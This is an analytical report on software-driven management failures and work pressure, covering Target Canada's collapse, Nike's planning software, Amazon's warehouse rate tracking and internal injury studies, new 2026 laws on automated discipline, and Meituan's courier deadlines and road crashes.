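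*Factum of the Applicants* (Sandler, Dacks and colleagues, 2015), Target's own explanation, listed four main causes: problems of scale, supply chain difficulties, prices and choice of products, and the lack of an online shop. It did not state how much each had contributed. Fortune (2015) put store locations first in its own list, and a later Fortune article called the Zellers sites "dismal". That later article also attributed both the empty shelves and the high prices to supply problems, so prices may not be an entirely separate cause.

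The chain's last months are the best evidence that better software would not have been enough. By late 2014 it had a year of Canadian sales history, cleaner data and fuller shelves. Managers forecast that sales at existing stores would rise about 6 percent in the quarter that included Christmas, but that increase did not come. When Target's new chief executive, Brian Cornell, toured stores in Ontario in January 2015, he found stocked shelves and few customers, according to a Reuters report that Castaldo cites. Repairing the supply chain did not bring shoppers back in time, perhaps because the early shortages had driven them away for good or because they had never much liked the prices and locations.

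### The losses and the departures

Target Canada lost money in every quarter after its first store opened. The worst quarterly loss was US$329 million, in late 2013, according to the *Pre-Filing Report of the Proposed Monitor* (2015) by Alvarez & Marsal, the firm that was to oversee the closure for the court. The chain still lost US$211 million in the quarter ending 1 November 2014, when supplies were improving. Sandler and colleagues projected total losses before tax of more than C$2.5 billion by the end of January 2015, over three times what Target had planned for. They expected no profit for at least five years. The parent company wrote off US$5.4 billion.

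The chain employed about 17,600 people when it sought creditor protection on 15 January 2015. Its parent company financed a trust to soften the closure's effect on them. Global News reported debts of roughly C$5 billion, including C$19,987 to an ice cream maker and nearly C$195,000 to the city of Barrie. The chain also owed money to other Target companies. Some suppliers suspected that it had built up inventory at their expense before the filing. Sandler replied that inventory had fallen by nearly C$100 million in the previous month, and that the chain's head of merchandising had learned of a possible filing only on 6 January.

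Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive who had made the property deal, stepped down in May 2014 with US$61 million in compensation. He left partly because of the Canadian losses and partly because hackers had stolen the personal data of 70 million American customers. Fisher left two weeks later. A former colleague said he "absolutely took the fall", although he had been carrying out Steinhafel's plan. Schindele returned to Minneapolis as a senior vice-president. Accenture, the main consultant on the SAP project, told Castaldo that its work had succeeded and that an independent review had found no connection between Accenture and the problems.

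### Nike and i2

Twelve years before Target's Canadian launch, Nike blamed new planning software for a similar mix of shortages and surpluses. On 26 February 2001 it cut its forecast of quarterly earnings from 50–55 cents a share to 34–38 cents. CNNfn's *Nike issues 3Q warning* (2001) led with the weak American shoe market, as did Nike's chairman, Phil Knight, who then cited "complications" with the new system, which came from i2 Technologies. Nike put the lost shoe sales at $80 million to $100 million. i2's chief executive, Sanjiv Sidhu, said that Nike had not followed his company's advice on installing the software, but he accepted that i2 was partly to blame because its engineers had run the installation team (Los Angeles Times, 2001).

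Shareholders of both companies sued, alleging in court papers cited in CIO's *Nike Rebounds* that the software ignored some factory orders, duplicated others and deleted order data after six to eight weeks. Nike's managers told the magazine that the system had been slow and had some bugs, but that they could also have taken more time and trained their planners better. Both companies admit that the installation went badly. Nike said it had fixed the faults by autumn 2000, and in spring 2001 it moved most of its shoe planning to SAP, whose software Target later struggled with. Nike could afford the mistake, since retailers ordered many of its shoes six months in advance and it still reported a profit of $97 million for the bad quarter, down from $145 million a year earlier (Nike 2001).

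## Work pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

Most Amazon warehouse workers can improve their performance scores only by moving faster, whereas some Target Canada analysts seem to have improved their scores for keeping products in stock by changing a setting. Amazon's American warehouses employed more than 740,000 people in 2023, not counting delivery drivers, who mostly work for separate contractors. In every year from 2017 to 2023, they recorded more injuries per worker than the industry average. Amazon and its critics disagree about whether the pace of work is a cause.

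Much of the public evidence comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (Senate HELP Committee, 2024), a report on an 18-month inquiry by the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The committee's chair, Senator Bernie Sanders, opened the inquiry, and its majority staff wrote the report, which argues against Amazon throughout. The staff interviewed 135 workers who had answered the committee's appeal for information, so the workers' accounts cannot show how common a practice is. Amazon calls the report "wrong on the facts" and notes that it has more than 800,000 front-line workers in the United States.

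Amazon's internal documents are better evidence, though incomplete. The company gave the Senate committee 285 documents and no emails. It handed over its studies of speed and injuries only after committee staff found the studies named in testimony from a safety case in Washington State.

### How the software times work

In a warehouse with robots, a low machine carries a tall set of shelves to a worker's station. A picker takes items off the shelves and puts them in a bin for packing, while a stower fills the shelves. Workers scan the items as they go, and the software records the time of each scan. It uses these times to calculate the worker's "rate", the number of items an hour, and "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans.

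One worker told the committee that he had to average 13 seconds or less per item scanned over the whole shift, including visits to the toilet, conversations with colleagues and machine breakdowns. That is about 277 items an hour. If he spends five minutes of an hour in the toilet, he must average just under 12 seconds per item in the remaining 55 minutes to scan the same number. If the walk is long and he is away for ten minutes, he must average less than 11.

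The software also adds up the time a worker is logged off without a valid reason, or logged on but inactive. Amazon calls this "unknown idle time" and told the committee that logged-off time starts to count once it reaches 30 minutes in total. Workers with more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift also accumulate "time off task". An older, stricter rule counted any gap of five minutes or more between scans.

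The software only has to count, average and rank, so none of these calculations needs machine learning. The scans show when a worker paused but not why. A jammed conveyor, an awkward box and a chat with a friend can all produce the same gap between scans.

The time allowed for a task can also be wrong. A packer near St. Louis had a card that listed the steps of her job and allowed 37 seconds to complete an order. She said the time was the same whether the box held one item or 20 to 30. The planners in Louisville also got their boarding times wrong, but they allowed more time for stops with more children.

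### Targets that Amazon does not call quotas

In 2022 Amazon called it a "misconception" that it had quotas. But one worker photographed a warehouse whiteboard that listed expected rates of 250 an hour for packing small boxes and 600 an hour for a machine that seals envelopes, or one envelope every six seconds. Senate staff saw a similar board on a tour of a Maryland warehouse.

In its reply to the report, Amazon says it has "performance expectations" based on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for the season. Its denial that it uses quotas is therefore accurate only if a quota means a number that never changes, a distinction that makes little difference to a worker who has to meet this week's number.

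To decide whom to discipline, Amazon compares each worker's speed over a week with that of others doing the same job in the same building. It flags the slowest 5 percent, who may receive a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. The process covers entry-level workers after their first 160 hours, or about 16 shifts.

Among 400 pickers, 20 will be in the slowest 5 percent however fast all 400 work. If the fear of being among them makes people speed up, the team's average rises, and the next week's expected rate may rise too. This effect may be limited. In 2020, flagged workers received a warning only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less, though it is unclear whether that condition still applies. Amazon also says it dismisses very few people for working too slowly.

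Many workstations offer computer games in which workers advance by working faster. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to speed anyone up. However, a junior manager showed Senate staff an internal checklist that included an instruction to make sure the games screen was on, and claimed that players became 20 percent more productive over time.

### What managers can change

A manager can excuse idle time. Amazon's records describe a worker at DuPont, Washington, who had 48 minutes of unknown idle time on 22 December 2023 and said he had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking to the toilet and back in a building of about a million square feet. The worker received a written warning for the remaining 34 minutes.

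This manager was allowed to override the software's count, and did so to some extent. But the conversation can come days or weeks later, when a worker may not remember what caused a given gap. Some workers told the committee that they kept notebooks or set timers on their watches to defend themselves.

Managers seem to have much less control over the targets. A spreadsheet that a worker gave the committee compares each person's speed with goals that appear to come from central databases. Junior managers said they had to speak to the slowest workers every shift and that their superiors judged them on the results. When a building misses its goals, its managers have to explain why to regional leaders. A manager who thinks the pace is unsafe can be lenient with one worker, but slowing everyone down would count against them.

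### Comparing injury rates

American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid. The committee used these records to calculate Amazon's rate of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers, and compared it with government averages for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, the benchmark Amazon prefers.

| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All large American warehouses |
|---|---|---|
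| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon says its recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023, which is close to the fall in the table. But almost all of that fall happened in 2020, and measuring from 2019 makes it look larger. According to the committee, the 2019 rate was 24 percent higher than the 2017 rate, which implies a rate of about 7.3 in 2017 and a fall of only about 10 percent from 2017 to 2023.

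Amazon also reports a 75 percent fall in injuries serious enough to make a worker miss at least a day of work. However, an employer can also lower this number by giving injured people lighter duties instead of time off.

Amazon considers large warehouses the fair comparison because its buildings in this category average 1,400 employees. The committee replies that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses had more than 1,000. Both can be true if a few very large buildings pull up the average. More seriously, those 168 made up about two-thirds of all the large warehouses in the country and employed nearly 80 percent of their workers, so the comparison group was mostly Amazon's own warehouses.

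The figures are also hard to reconcile. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's overall rate of 6.54, all other large warehouses would need a rate of about 1 for the average to be 5.4, which is implausible. Either Amazon's large warehouses are safer than its small ones, or the employers' records do not match the government's survey.

Warehouses of all sizes averaged 4.8 injuries per 100 workers in 2023. Amazon's rate was 36 percent higher, though the committee puts the gap at 31 percent. When the committee left Amazon out of the average, it found that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of other warehouses in each of the seven years. This does not prove that pace is the cause, because a warehouse where forklifts move whole pallets has different hazards from one where people pick single items by hand.

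Amazon objects that the committee ignored its courier and express delivery sites, which had an injury rate of 6.3 in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. This is a reasonable objection to calling the whole company uniquely dangerous, but it isn't relevant to the warehouses. The committee also suspects that Amazon's first-aid staff keep injuries off the record by delaying referrals to doctors. Amazon denies this and says a federal investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

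Amazon mainly argues that it has delivered faster while injuries have fallen. It says it did this by storing products closer to customers, not by pushing people harder. If so, faster delivery doesn't show how working faster affects a picker's back. Amazon's own researchers had tried to find that out.

### Project Soteria

In early March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring workers' rates and let them take unlimited unpaid time off. About two weeks later it paused automatic warnings for slow work. Injuries in its warehouses fell 40 percent below their 2019 level, and the company set up Project Soteria to find out why. The researchers analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. They tested 42 possible influences on injuries, including the weight people lifted, the number of orders, warnings and previous injuries.

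The team concluded that the pause in speed discipline had helped to reduce injuries. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for speed, which the team attributed to stress and fear of dismissal. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 percent lower chance of reporting an injury. The factors most strongly linked to injury included the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight lifted.

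These causes are hard to separate with this design because Amazon changed several policies within weeks of each other, during a pandemic that was changing much else. Someone with a sore back could take unpaid leave instead of reporting it, so some of the fall may have been in reports rather than injuries. Injuries could also lead to warnings, if people who are already hurt slow down, receive a warning and report the injury afterwards.

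Austin Nichols, an economist at Amazon, made a similar criticism when he testified in the Washington case in October 2023. He said he was concerned that Soteria had not controlled for other factors, and he disagreed that the pause had caused the fall. Amazon now calls the project "flawed and inaccurate".

Soteria's team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause and to test more generous time off. According to the team's August 2020 report, the leaders turned down both requests because they wanted proposals that would make the work safer "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or making deliveries late. Soteria may well have been weak research, but the leaders did not give that as their reason in 2020, and the critique of its method came two years later.

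Amazon also says it never used Soteria, and the committee says it has seen no evidence that Amazon adopted any recommendation. Both statements seem too strong. In August 2020 the team proposed flagging the slowest 3 percent of workers instead of the slowest 5 percent. When Amazon resumed disciplining workers for slow work that October, it used 3 percent, though it later returned to 5.

After the refusals, the team switched from looking for ways to reduce injuries to looking for the fastest picking rate that would keep injuries below a set level. It found that the rate could rise from 282 to 341 items an hour, but only if Amazon filled every position and increased unpaid time off by more than 600 percent. The solution also required many more warnings, which the same report had linked to injuries. Amazon does not seem to have adopted it.

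In 2021 the team tried moving pickers to a different job for at least a quarter of each shift. At one warehouse in Washington, musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and nerves) fell by half between April and June. Picking slowed at first from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above 300. The trial was small, covering one building for three months, but it suggests that warehouses can protect workers without losing much speed. Amazon says it has since introduced some job rotation, but it did not tell the committee whether this came from the trial.

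### The second team

The Soteria team next proposed slowing the robots by leaving a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before new shelves arrived at a worker's station. Heather MacDougall, then Amazon's vice-president for workplace health and safety, had already asked a group of economists, engineers and scientists called Core AI to audit the project. In 2022 Core AI reanalysed Soteria's data and found the opposite relationship. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that slower workers might have more "frailty", meaning a greater underlying likelihood of injury.

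The committee objects that ergonomics means fitting jobs to people, not blaming people who don't fit them. That is a good reason not to use frailty as an excuse, but it does not disprove the hypothesis. Fit and experienced people may well be both faster and less likely to get hurt.

Core AI could not test the more important question of whether the same person becomes more likely to get hurt when Amazon demands a faster pace. It had no data on workers' targets and could not follow an individual from one day to the next. Core AI acknowledged in its report that people with high targets might rush and injure themselves more often, and that some workers might report an injury after it had already slowed them down. If one worker comfortably manages 250 an hour, that is no evidence that a colleague who manages 100 could safely go faster.

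Soteria had proposed a direct test, which would have slowed the robots in randomly chosen buildings and compared injuries there with those in the other buildings. Core AI recommended against the trial, and Amazon did not run it. Instead, the company tried holding short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than once a month, for people in their first six months. It concluded that this reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries in that group.

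In 2022, another Amazon team studied injuries and productivity using data from January 2017 to April 2022. It found a strong correlation between the two in warehouses where robots bring smaller items to workers, but a weak one or none in several other kinds of building. One possible explanation is that robots remove the pauses workers used to get when walking between shelves, but the team did not test this or any other explanation. An Amazon witness in the Washington case said the team had left out factors such as how long people had worked there.

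### Project Elderwand

Another group, Project Elderwand, studied how the number of items a person picks affects the lower back. Around 2021 it calculated an upper limit of 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. Pickers have an hour of breaks, so the limit to compare with their rates is about 216 picks per hour of work.

| | Items per hour of work | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Elderwand's upper limit | 216 | 16.7 |
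| Average for pickers, August 2021 | 266 | 13.5 |
| A building where pickers handle 3,000 a shift | 333 | 10.8 |
| Target reported by three pickers | 350 | 10.3 |
| Highest target reported by a picker | 450 | 8.0 |

At the average speed, a picker reaches 1,940 picks after about seven and a quarter hours of work, with an hour and three-quarters left in the shift. At 350 picks an hour, it takes about five and a half hours. The limit of 1,940 was at the high end of Elderwand's range, which began at 1,690. The team calculated that above this range, the total compression of the lower back during a shift exceeds a recommended level.

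Elderwand estimated that keeping to 1,940 picks would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. Going from the average of 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1 percent cut, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. Elderwand also reported that every additional 100 picks raised the risk of injury by 0.7 to 0.9 percent. On that basis, 458 fewer picks would reduce the risk by only about 3 to 4 percent. The two estimates may measure different kinds of injury, but the benefit of the limit is much less certain than such an exact number suggests.

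The team proposed to enforce the limit with a program that already interrupted workers once an hour to suggest 30 seconds of stretching or breathing. These pauses had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal injuries, according to Elderwand's paper. The new version would stop giving work to anyone who was going too fast until they took a break. Amazon approved a preliminary trial to see how this would affect operations. The team warned beforehand that the trial would be too small to measure the effect on injuries.

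Amazon now says that the trial showed the intervention to be "ineffective". Its witness in the Washington case said the program could not enforce the limit because of the way it sampled people's work. If the program did not slow people down, the trial provides no evidence about whether working more slowly would protect their backs. Amazon could have tried another method, such as lowering the targets. It says it chose other ways to reduce strain, including software that directs people to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height. By its own measurements, this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent.

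### Fines and court cases

Washington State's labour department made the most direct challenge to the pace of work. It issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022 and accused the company of knowingly putting workers at risk. Amazon appealed, and a judge threw out the citations in July 2024. According to Amazon, the ruling followed six weeks of testimony, found that the department had not established that the pace was hazardous, and survived an appeal. The state said it planned to appeal again.

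The committee mentions this outcome only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. In that case, both sides could question witnesses about Soteria and Elderwand, which the Senate inquiry did not allow. The ruling means the state failed to prove its case. It does not establish that the pace is safe, but it is a serious setback for anyone who relies on the same documents.

Federal penalties are small. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can fine an employer just over $16,000 for each serious violation. Between February 2022 and February 2024, it cited Amazon for more than 50 violations and proposed less than $300,000 in total fines. Amazon's profit in 2023 was $36.9 billion, or more than $300,000 every five minutes. OSHA also recommended fewer repetitions and longer or more frequent breaks at several warehouses, but Amazon contests most of its citations, and an employer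 does not have to correct a hazard while contesting the citation.

In June 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas, according to a New York Times report that the committee cites. That is about twenty times what OSHA had proposed in fines over two years. Amazon responded that it did not have "fixed quotas".

### What quota laws leave alone

California's quota law, AB 701, requires employers to tell warehouse workers their quotas and what can happen if they fall short. It also prohibits quotas that prevent workers from taking their breaks or using the toilet. By the end of 2024, four states had laws requiring this kind of disclosure.

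Disclosing a quota lets a worker prepare a defence and makes it harder for an employer to punish someone for missing a target they didn't know about, but it doesn't lower the target. A warehouse could post a target of 350 picks an hour and allow every break, and the target would still be 62 percent above Elderwand's limit. Quota laws can prohibit targets that conflict with safety rules, but this helps only if a rule covers the hazard. The committee wants Congress to pass a national quota law that would also require OSHA to write an ergonomics standard aimed at preventing injuries from repeated movements.

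### Laws passed in 2026

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947). From 1 July 2027 the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The act does not define "primarily", so the courts will probably have to define it.

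The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and describe the employee's data on request, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act.

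In October 2025, Newsom had vetoed a broader bill that would have required employers to notify workers about automated systems in many more situations. He objected that the requirement would burden companies that used "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new act covers only discipline and dismissal, and excludes independent contractors.

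Amazon's list of its slowest workers would probably fall under the act, since the definition includes software that uses data analysis to produce a score or classification. But the act might change little for someone who picked too slowly. The reviewer would find the scans accurate and confirm the warning, without having to ask whether the target was safe. In DuPont, a manager reviewed the worker's idle time and issued the warning anyway. The act should help more when the record is wrong, for example if the software counted time lost to a broken conveyor as idleness.

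New South Wales has gone further by treating the pace of work as a safety matter. Its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act on 12 February 2026. The act covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform" (quoted in OHS Reps, *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*, 2026). Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that these systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. The risks they must assess include excessive workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, according to LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW* (2026). The law firm Holding Redlich (2026) says a business remains responsible even if another company's algorithm allocates the work.

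A regulator with these powers could challenge a picking target without waiting for a worker to be dismissed, and an internal study like Elderwand's would help show that the company knew of the risk. The company could still argue in court that a slower pace was not reasonably practicable.

The act received assent on 18 February 2026, but the new duties begin on a date that the government has to proclaim. In April, the state's regulator, SafeWork NSW, still listed only three provisions as in force in its *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. They concern guidelines for a new power that lets permit holders, usually union officials, inspect digital work systems.

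## Delivery deadlines and road crashes among China's food couriers

Software sets the pace of work for China's food couriers, as it does for Amazon's pickers, but couriers make up lost time on public roads, usually on electric bikes. Meituan, whose main rival was Ele.me, had 67 percent of the delivery market in early 2020, according to Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). That September, the magazine Renwu published Lai's long investigation, *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery riders, trapped in the system"). It blamed both companies' deadlines for couriers' speeding and crashes, and included the claim that couriers who broke traffic rules were supplying data that shortened later deadlines.

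### How Meituan assigns an order

Meituan's dispatch software combines conventional optimisation with machine learning. It assigns a city's new orders every 30 seconds, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024). For each promising match between a courier and an order, the software plans the courier's route as if the courier had already taken the order. It then scores the match, partly on how late the food would be and how much further the courier would have to ride, and searches for the set of assignments with the best scores overall.

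A courier may carry as many as five orders at lunchtime, so one slow kitchen can make several customers wait. To allow for this, the software simulates different cooking times and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose that in ten simulated trips one courier is on time in eight, 5 minutes late in another and 15 minutes late in the last. The average delay is 2 minutes, but the worst two trips average 10. A second courier is always 4 minutes late. The software combines the two averages as

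(1 − α) × average delay + α × average delay in the worst trips,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how cautious the system is. With α at 0.1, the first courier scores 2.8 and the second 4, so the first gets the order. With α at 0.5, the first scores 6 and the second still scores 4. The system tends to be more cautious during the lunch peak and in extreme weather.

The software also learns from couriers. The engineers' first formula for good routes used distance and lateness, but it did not capture how couriers make decisions, so they fitted a new one to the routes couriers had taken. Another model learns from experienced couriers which orders go well together. The system bases its targets on past results, and managers can raise the targets.

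A courier in difficulty can ask the app to pass an order to another courier, who may refuse it. The app can also propose a transfer without being asked. About 1 percent of orders were transferred in June 2022.

### Where the deadline comes from

Meituan says it makes four estimates of the delivery time for each order and uses the longest as the courier's deadline, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). A machine-learning model produces one estimate from the details of the order and from local supply and demand. The company calls the other three "protection times". The first allows for the city's geography, traffic and pandemic controls. The second is based on how long each step usually takes, including cooking and the rides to the restaurant and the customer. The third depends mainly on distance.

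Cooking and handover are the hardest parts of a delivery to predict. Wang Shengyao, a Meituan algorithm specialist, has written that actual cooking times are hard to determine even for completed orders. One courier told Renwu that he arrived to collect a soup and waited 40 minutes while the restaurant cooked it. Meituan says it studies how long couriers take to get up and down buildings, but a courier in Chongqing described a 74-storey tower where all the couriers shared one goods lift and he waited more than ten minutes each way. Even if an estimate is right on average, a courier can still be late on a given day.

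According to Lai, freelance couriers lost half their fee if a delivery was even one second late. Full-time couriers worked for local delivery stations, whose ratings and payment per order fell if more than about 3 percent of their orders were late. The lowest-ranked tenth of stations in each region risked elimination at the end of the year.

Station managers therefore had little reason to ease the pressure. At one Meituan station the software stopped assigning orders to anyone who already had 12, but a manager could assign more by hand, and one courier ended up with 26. An Ele.me manager said managers stepped in to get the most out of every courier. The Meituan station's former manager, whom Renwu calls Jin Zhuangzhuang, said he could once ask the company to shrink the delivery area when orders overwhelmed his staff. After 2018 the company no longer allowed his station to make that request.

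### The feedback loop

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had spoken to nearly 100 couriers, described a feedback loop to Renwu. Couriers ride faster because they fear the penalties, so the platform records shorter delivery times. The algorithm learns from those records and shortens the deadlines again.

In a hypothetical example, a delivery takes 35 minutes if the courier obeys the traffic rules. The software sets each new deadline by adding 2 minutes to the average time of recent deliveries. Couriers cannot predict how long they will wait for kitchens and lifts, so they aim to arrive 4 minutes before the deadline.

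| Round | Deadline | Average delivery time | Minutes saved by breaking traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 38 | 34 | 1 |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 3 |
| 4 | 34 | 30 | 5 |

By the fourth round, a courier who obeys the rules is late even when nothing goes wrong. The deadline falls by 2 minutes a round because couriers leave a margin of 4 minutes and the software adds back only 2. If it added back all 4, the deadline would stay at 40 minutes. A fixed minimum deadline based on lawful riding would also stop the fall.

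Meituan uses the longest of four time estimates, which could provide such a minimum, but only if at least one estimate does not depend on how fast couriers have been riding. If the "usual" time for each step comes from recent deliveries, it will shrink along with the other estimates as couriers ride faster.

Deadlines got shorter. Jin said that Meituan's longest limit for a 3-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the industry's average delivery time fell by 10 minutes in the three years to 2019. Liang and colleagues show that Meituan trains its dispatch software on couriers' past behaviour, although they describe this for routes and groups of orders rather than deadlines.

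None of this proves that the loop caused the cuts. Jin learned of the new limits from "speed-up" notices, and a drop of 15 minutes in one year looks more like a management decision than gradual learning by an algorithm. Delivery times can also fall for harmless reasons, such as more couriers working near each restaurant. Sun herself told Renwu that the platforms make the rules and the programmers carry them out. Meituan and Ele.me would not let their algorithm teams discuss the system with the magazine. Caixin's account of a "vicious cycle" summarised Renwu's investigation, so it is not independent confirmation. The loop is plausible, and Meituan could test this by comparing its deadlines for the same journey over several years with the speeds it had recorded.

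Deadlines may also have been too short because they were based on walking routes, which ignore one-way streets. Several couriers told Renwu that Meituan's navigation had sent them against the traffic, in one case for nearly 2 kilometres. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for a few days found that the app gave her walking directions and based her deadlines on them. If the walking route is 2 kilometres and the lawful route 3, a courier riding at 20 km/h needs 9 minutes instead of 6, so the deadline would be 3 minutes short even if no courier had ever broken a rule.

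### What the crash figures show

Shanghai's police have published some of the most detailed figures. They combine food and parcel couriers, and the dead and injured may include people who were not couriers. The 2020 figures come from the news site Huanqiu.

| Period in Shanghai | Crashes | Deaths | Injuries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 117 | 9 | 134 | Sina Online |
| January–June 2019 | 325 | 5 | 324 | Caixin |
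| 1 January–28 December 2020 | 423 | 7 | 347 | Huanqiu |

Recorded crashes rose from about 10 a month in 2017 to 54 a month in early 2019, then fell to about 36 a month in 2020. The number of crashes per death rose from 13 in 2017 to 65 in early 2019. Crashes are unlikely to have become that much less deadly in two years, so the police were probably recording more minor ones. Deaths, which are harder to miss, stayed below one a month throughout. The figures do not include how many couriers were on the road or how far they rode, so they cannot be used to tell whether the work became more dangerous.

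Figures for traffic offences are even harder to interpret. Police in Shenzhen recorded 71,000 offences by food couriers in 2020, more than eleven times as many as the year before, but they had also stepped up enforcement. In Chengdu, police recorded nearly 10,000 offences, 196 crashes and 155 deaths and injuries among couriers over seven months of 2018. Renwu described the casualties as one courier killed or injured a day, though the figure is closer to three every four days.

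Sun told the magazine that shorter deadlines were definitely the most important cause of the rise in crashes. Couriers' accounts support a link. One in Shanghai said he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved five minutes each time. Another estimated that he would complete half as many orders a day if he obeyed the rules.

The second courier's estimate also suggests another cause. Couriers are paid per order, so they can earn more by breaking traffic rules even when the deadline is generous. A courier interviewed by Huanqiu said that running a light might let him take one more order. Bonuses add to this incentive. In one city, a freelance Meituan courier received an extra 140 yuan for completing 140 orders in a week with 97 percent on time, and 220 yuan for completing 200. Many couriers also rode dangerous bikes. None of the nearly 30 couriers Renwu interviewed had a bike that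 met the national standard, which limits speed to 25 km/h, and most of their bikes could reach about 40 km/h.

An experiment could separate these causes. Liang and colleagues tested changes to the dispatch software in groups of five and nine cities for at least two weeks, and reported small improvements in punctuality and distance. Meituan could run the same kind of trial with longer deadlines. Crashes are too rare to compare in a two-week trial, so Meituan could use the couriers' location data to measure speeding and wrong-way riding, which are common enough to compare in that time.

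### Extra minutes and published methods

Both companies responded on 9 September 2020, the day after Renwu's article appeared. Ele.me added a button that let customers give the courier five or ten extra minutes. Critics said this made customers responsible for a problem the company had created. Meituan apologised, promised couriers eight more minutes per order, and said it would reduce penalties and extend deadlines further in dangerous weather. Eight minutes is just over a third of the 22 that Jin saw cut from delivery times between 2016 and 2018. Chuang (2020), a collective that translated the article into English, noted that couriers complained the unrealistic directions remained.

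A year later, on 10 September 2021, Meituan published its explanation of the four estimates. Caixin reported that the company was also working on extra time for restaurant delays, holiday rushes and extreme weather, and on showing customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Meituan had introduced the range by early 2025. The range could help couriers if the penalty starts only when it ends, but would change little if it were shown only to customers. Some couriers had already found that the customer's app showed an earlier arrival time than their own app did, by ten minutes in one case.

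Meituan later said it would phase out cash deductions for late deliveries by the end of 2025. This removes a direct reason to speed, but part of the pressure will remain if late couriers lose bonuses or receive fewer orders instead.

Meituan had already relaxed its deadlines during severe Covid-19 outbreaks, when couriers were scarce. It tolerated late deliveries and changed the software's objective from delivering on time to completing the orders.

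### From the "strictest algorithm" to the 2024 campaign

On 26 July 2021 China's market regulator and six other agencies issued guidance on couriers' pay, insurance and deadlines. They told platforms to assess couriers against a middle standard instead of the "strictest algorithm", and to relax delivery times. If five couriers take 28, 32, 36, 40 and 44 minutes over the same journey, the strictest standard is 28 minutes and the middle is 36. The middle standard helps slower couriers at once, but deadlines still shorten when couriers speed up to meet them. If all five ride 4 minutes faster to avoid being late, the middle falls to 32.

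China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Under them, companies that schedule work with algorithms must protect workers' pay and rest, and improve how their software assigns orders, calculates pay and working hours, and rewards or penalises workers. Some companies must also register details of their algorithms with the authorities.

A notice published by the grocery chain Hema shows how a company can respond to such rules. Hema promises never to be guided by the "shortest time" or the "strictest algorithm". It says that it allows for weather and road conditions, and that dispatchers can reassign deliveries when couriers report problems. But the notice gives general principles without specific time limits, so a courier could not use it to check whether a particular deadline was fair.

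From November 2024 to February 2025, the internet regulator and three other agencies ran a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms. One aim was to stop platforms from cutting delivery times so far that traffic offences and crashes increased. They asked companies to inspect their own algorithms first and planned to follow with official checks. The agencies at least identified the right outcomes to measure, but a company inspecting itself has an interest in finding little wrong.

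Police mostly dealt with individual couriers. In Shanghai's Pudong district, they made couriers wear numbered vests and gave each one 36 points. Couriers lost 6 points for running a red light, 3 for riding against the traffic, and 12 for not wearing the vest. A courier who lost all 36 could be dismissed or permanently banned from the platform. Renwu's reporters counted couriers on one avenue and found that more than 70 percent wore the vests by day, but far fewer did after dark, when the traffic police had gone home. Some wore the vest and broke the rules anyway, since they would lose fewer points if a camera caught them breaking a traffic rule than if an officer caught them without the vest.

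### Did the work change?

Couriers still complained after the changes of 2020 and 2021. In November 2022 Legal Daily (2022) quoted a courier who said that deadlines still assumed the shortest route, even where that meant riding against traffic, and that a late order could cost up to 70 percent of the fee. Another courier, He Tingting, lost 3.8 yuan of a 4.8-yuan fee for being 11 minutes late. She had 45 minutes to ride about 8.6 kilometres and spent five of them finding the restaurant, so she needed to average about 13 km/h. Her bike's limit was 25 km/h, but because of the many traffic lights she averaged only about 10. These two accounts may not be typical, but they show that the published method had not solved the problem for everyone.

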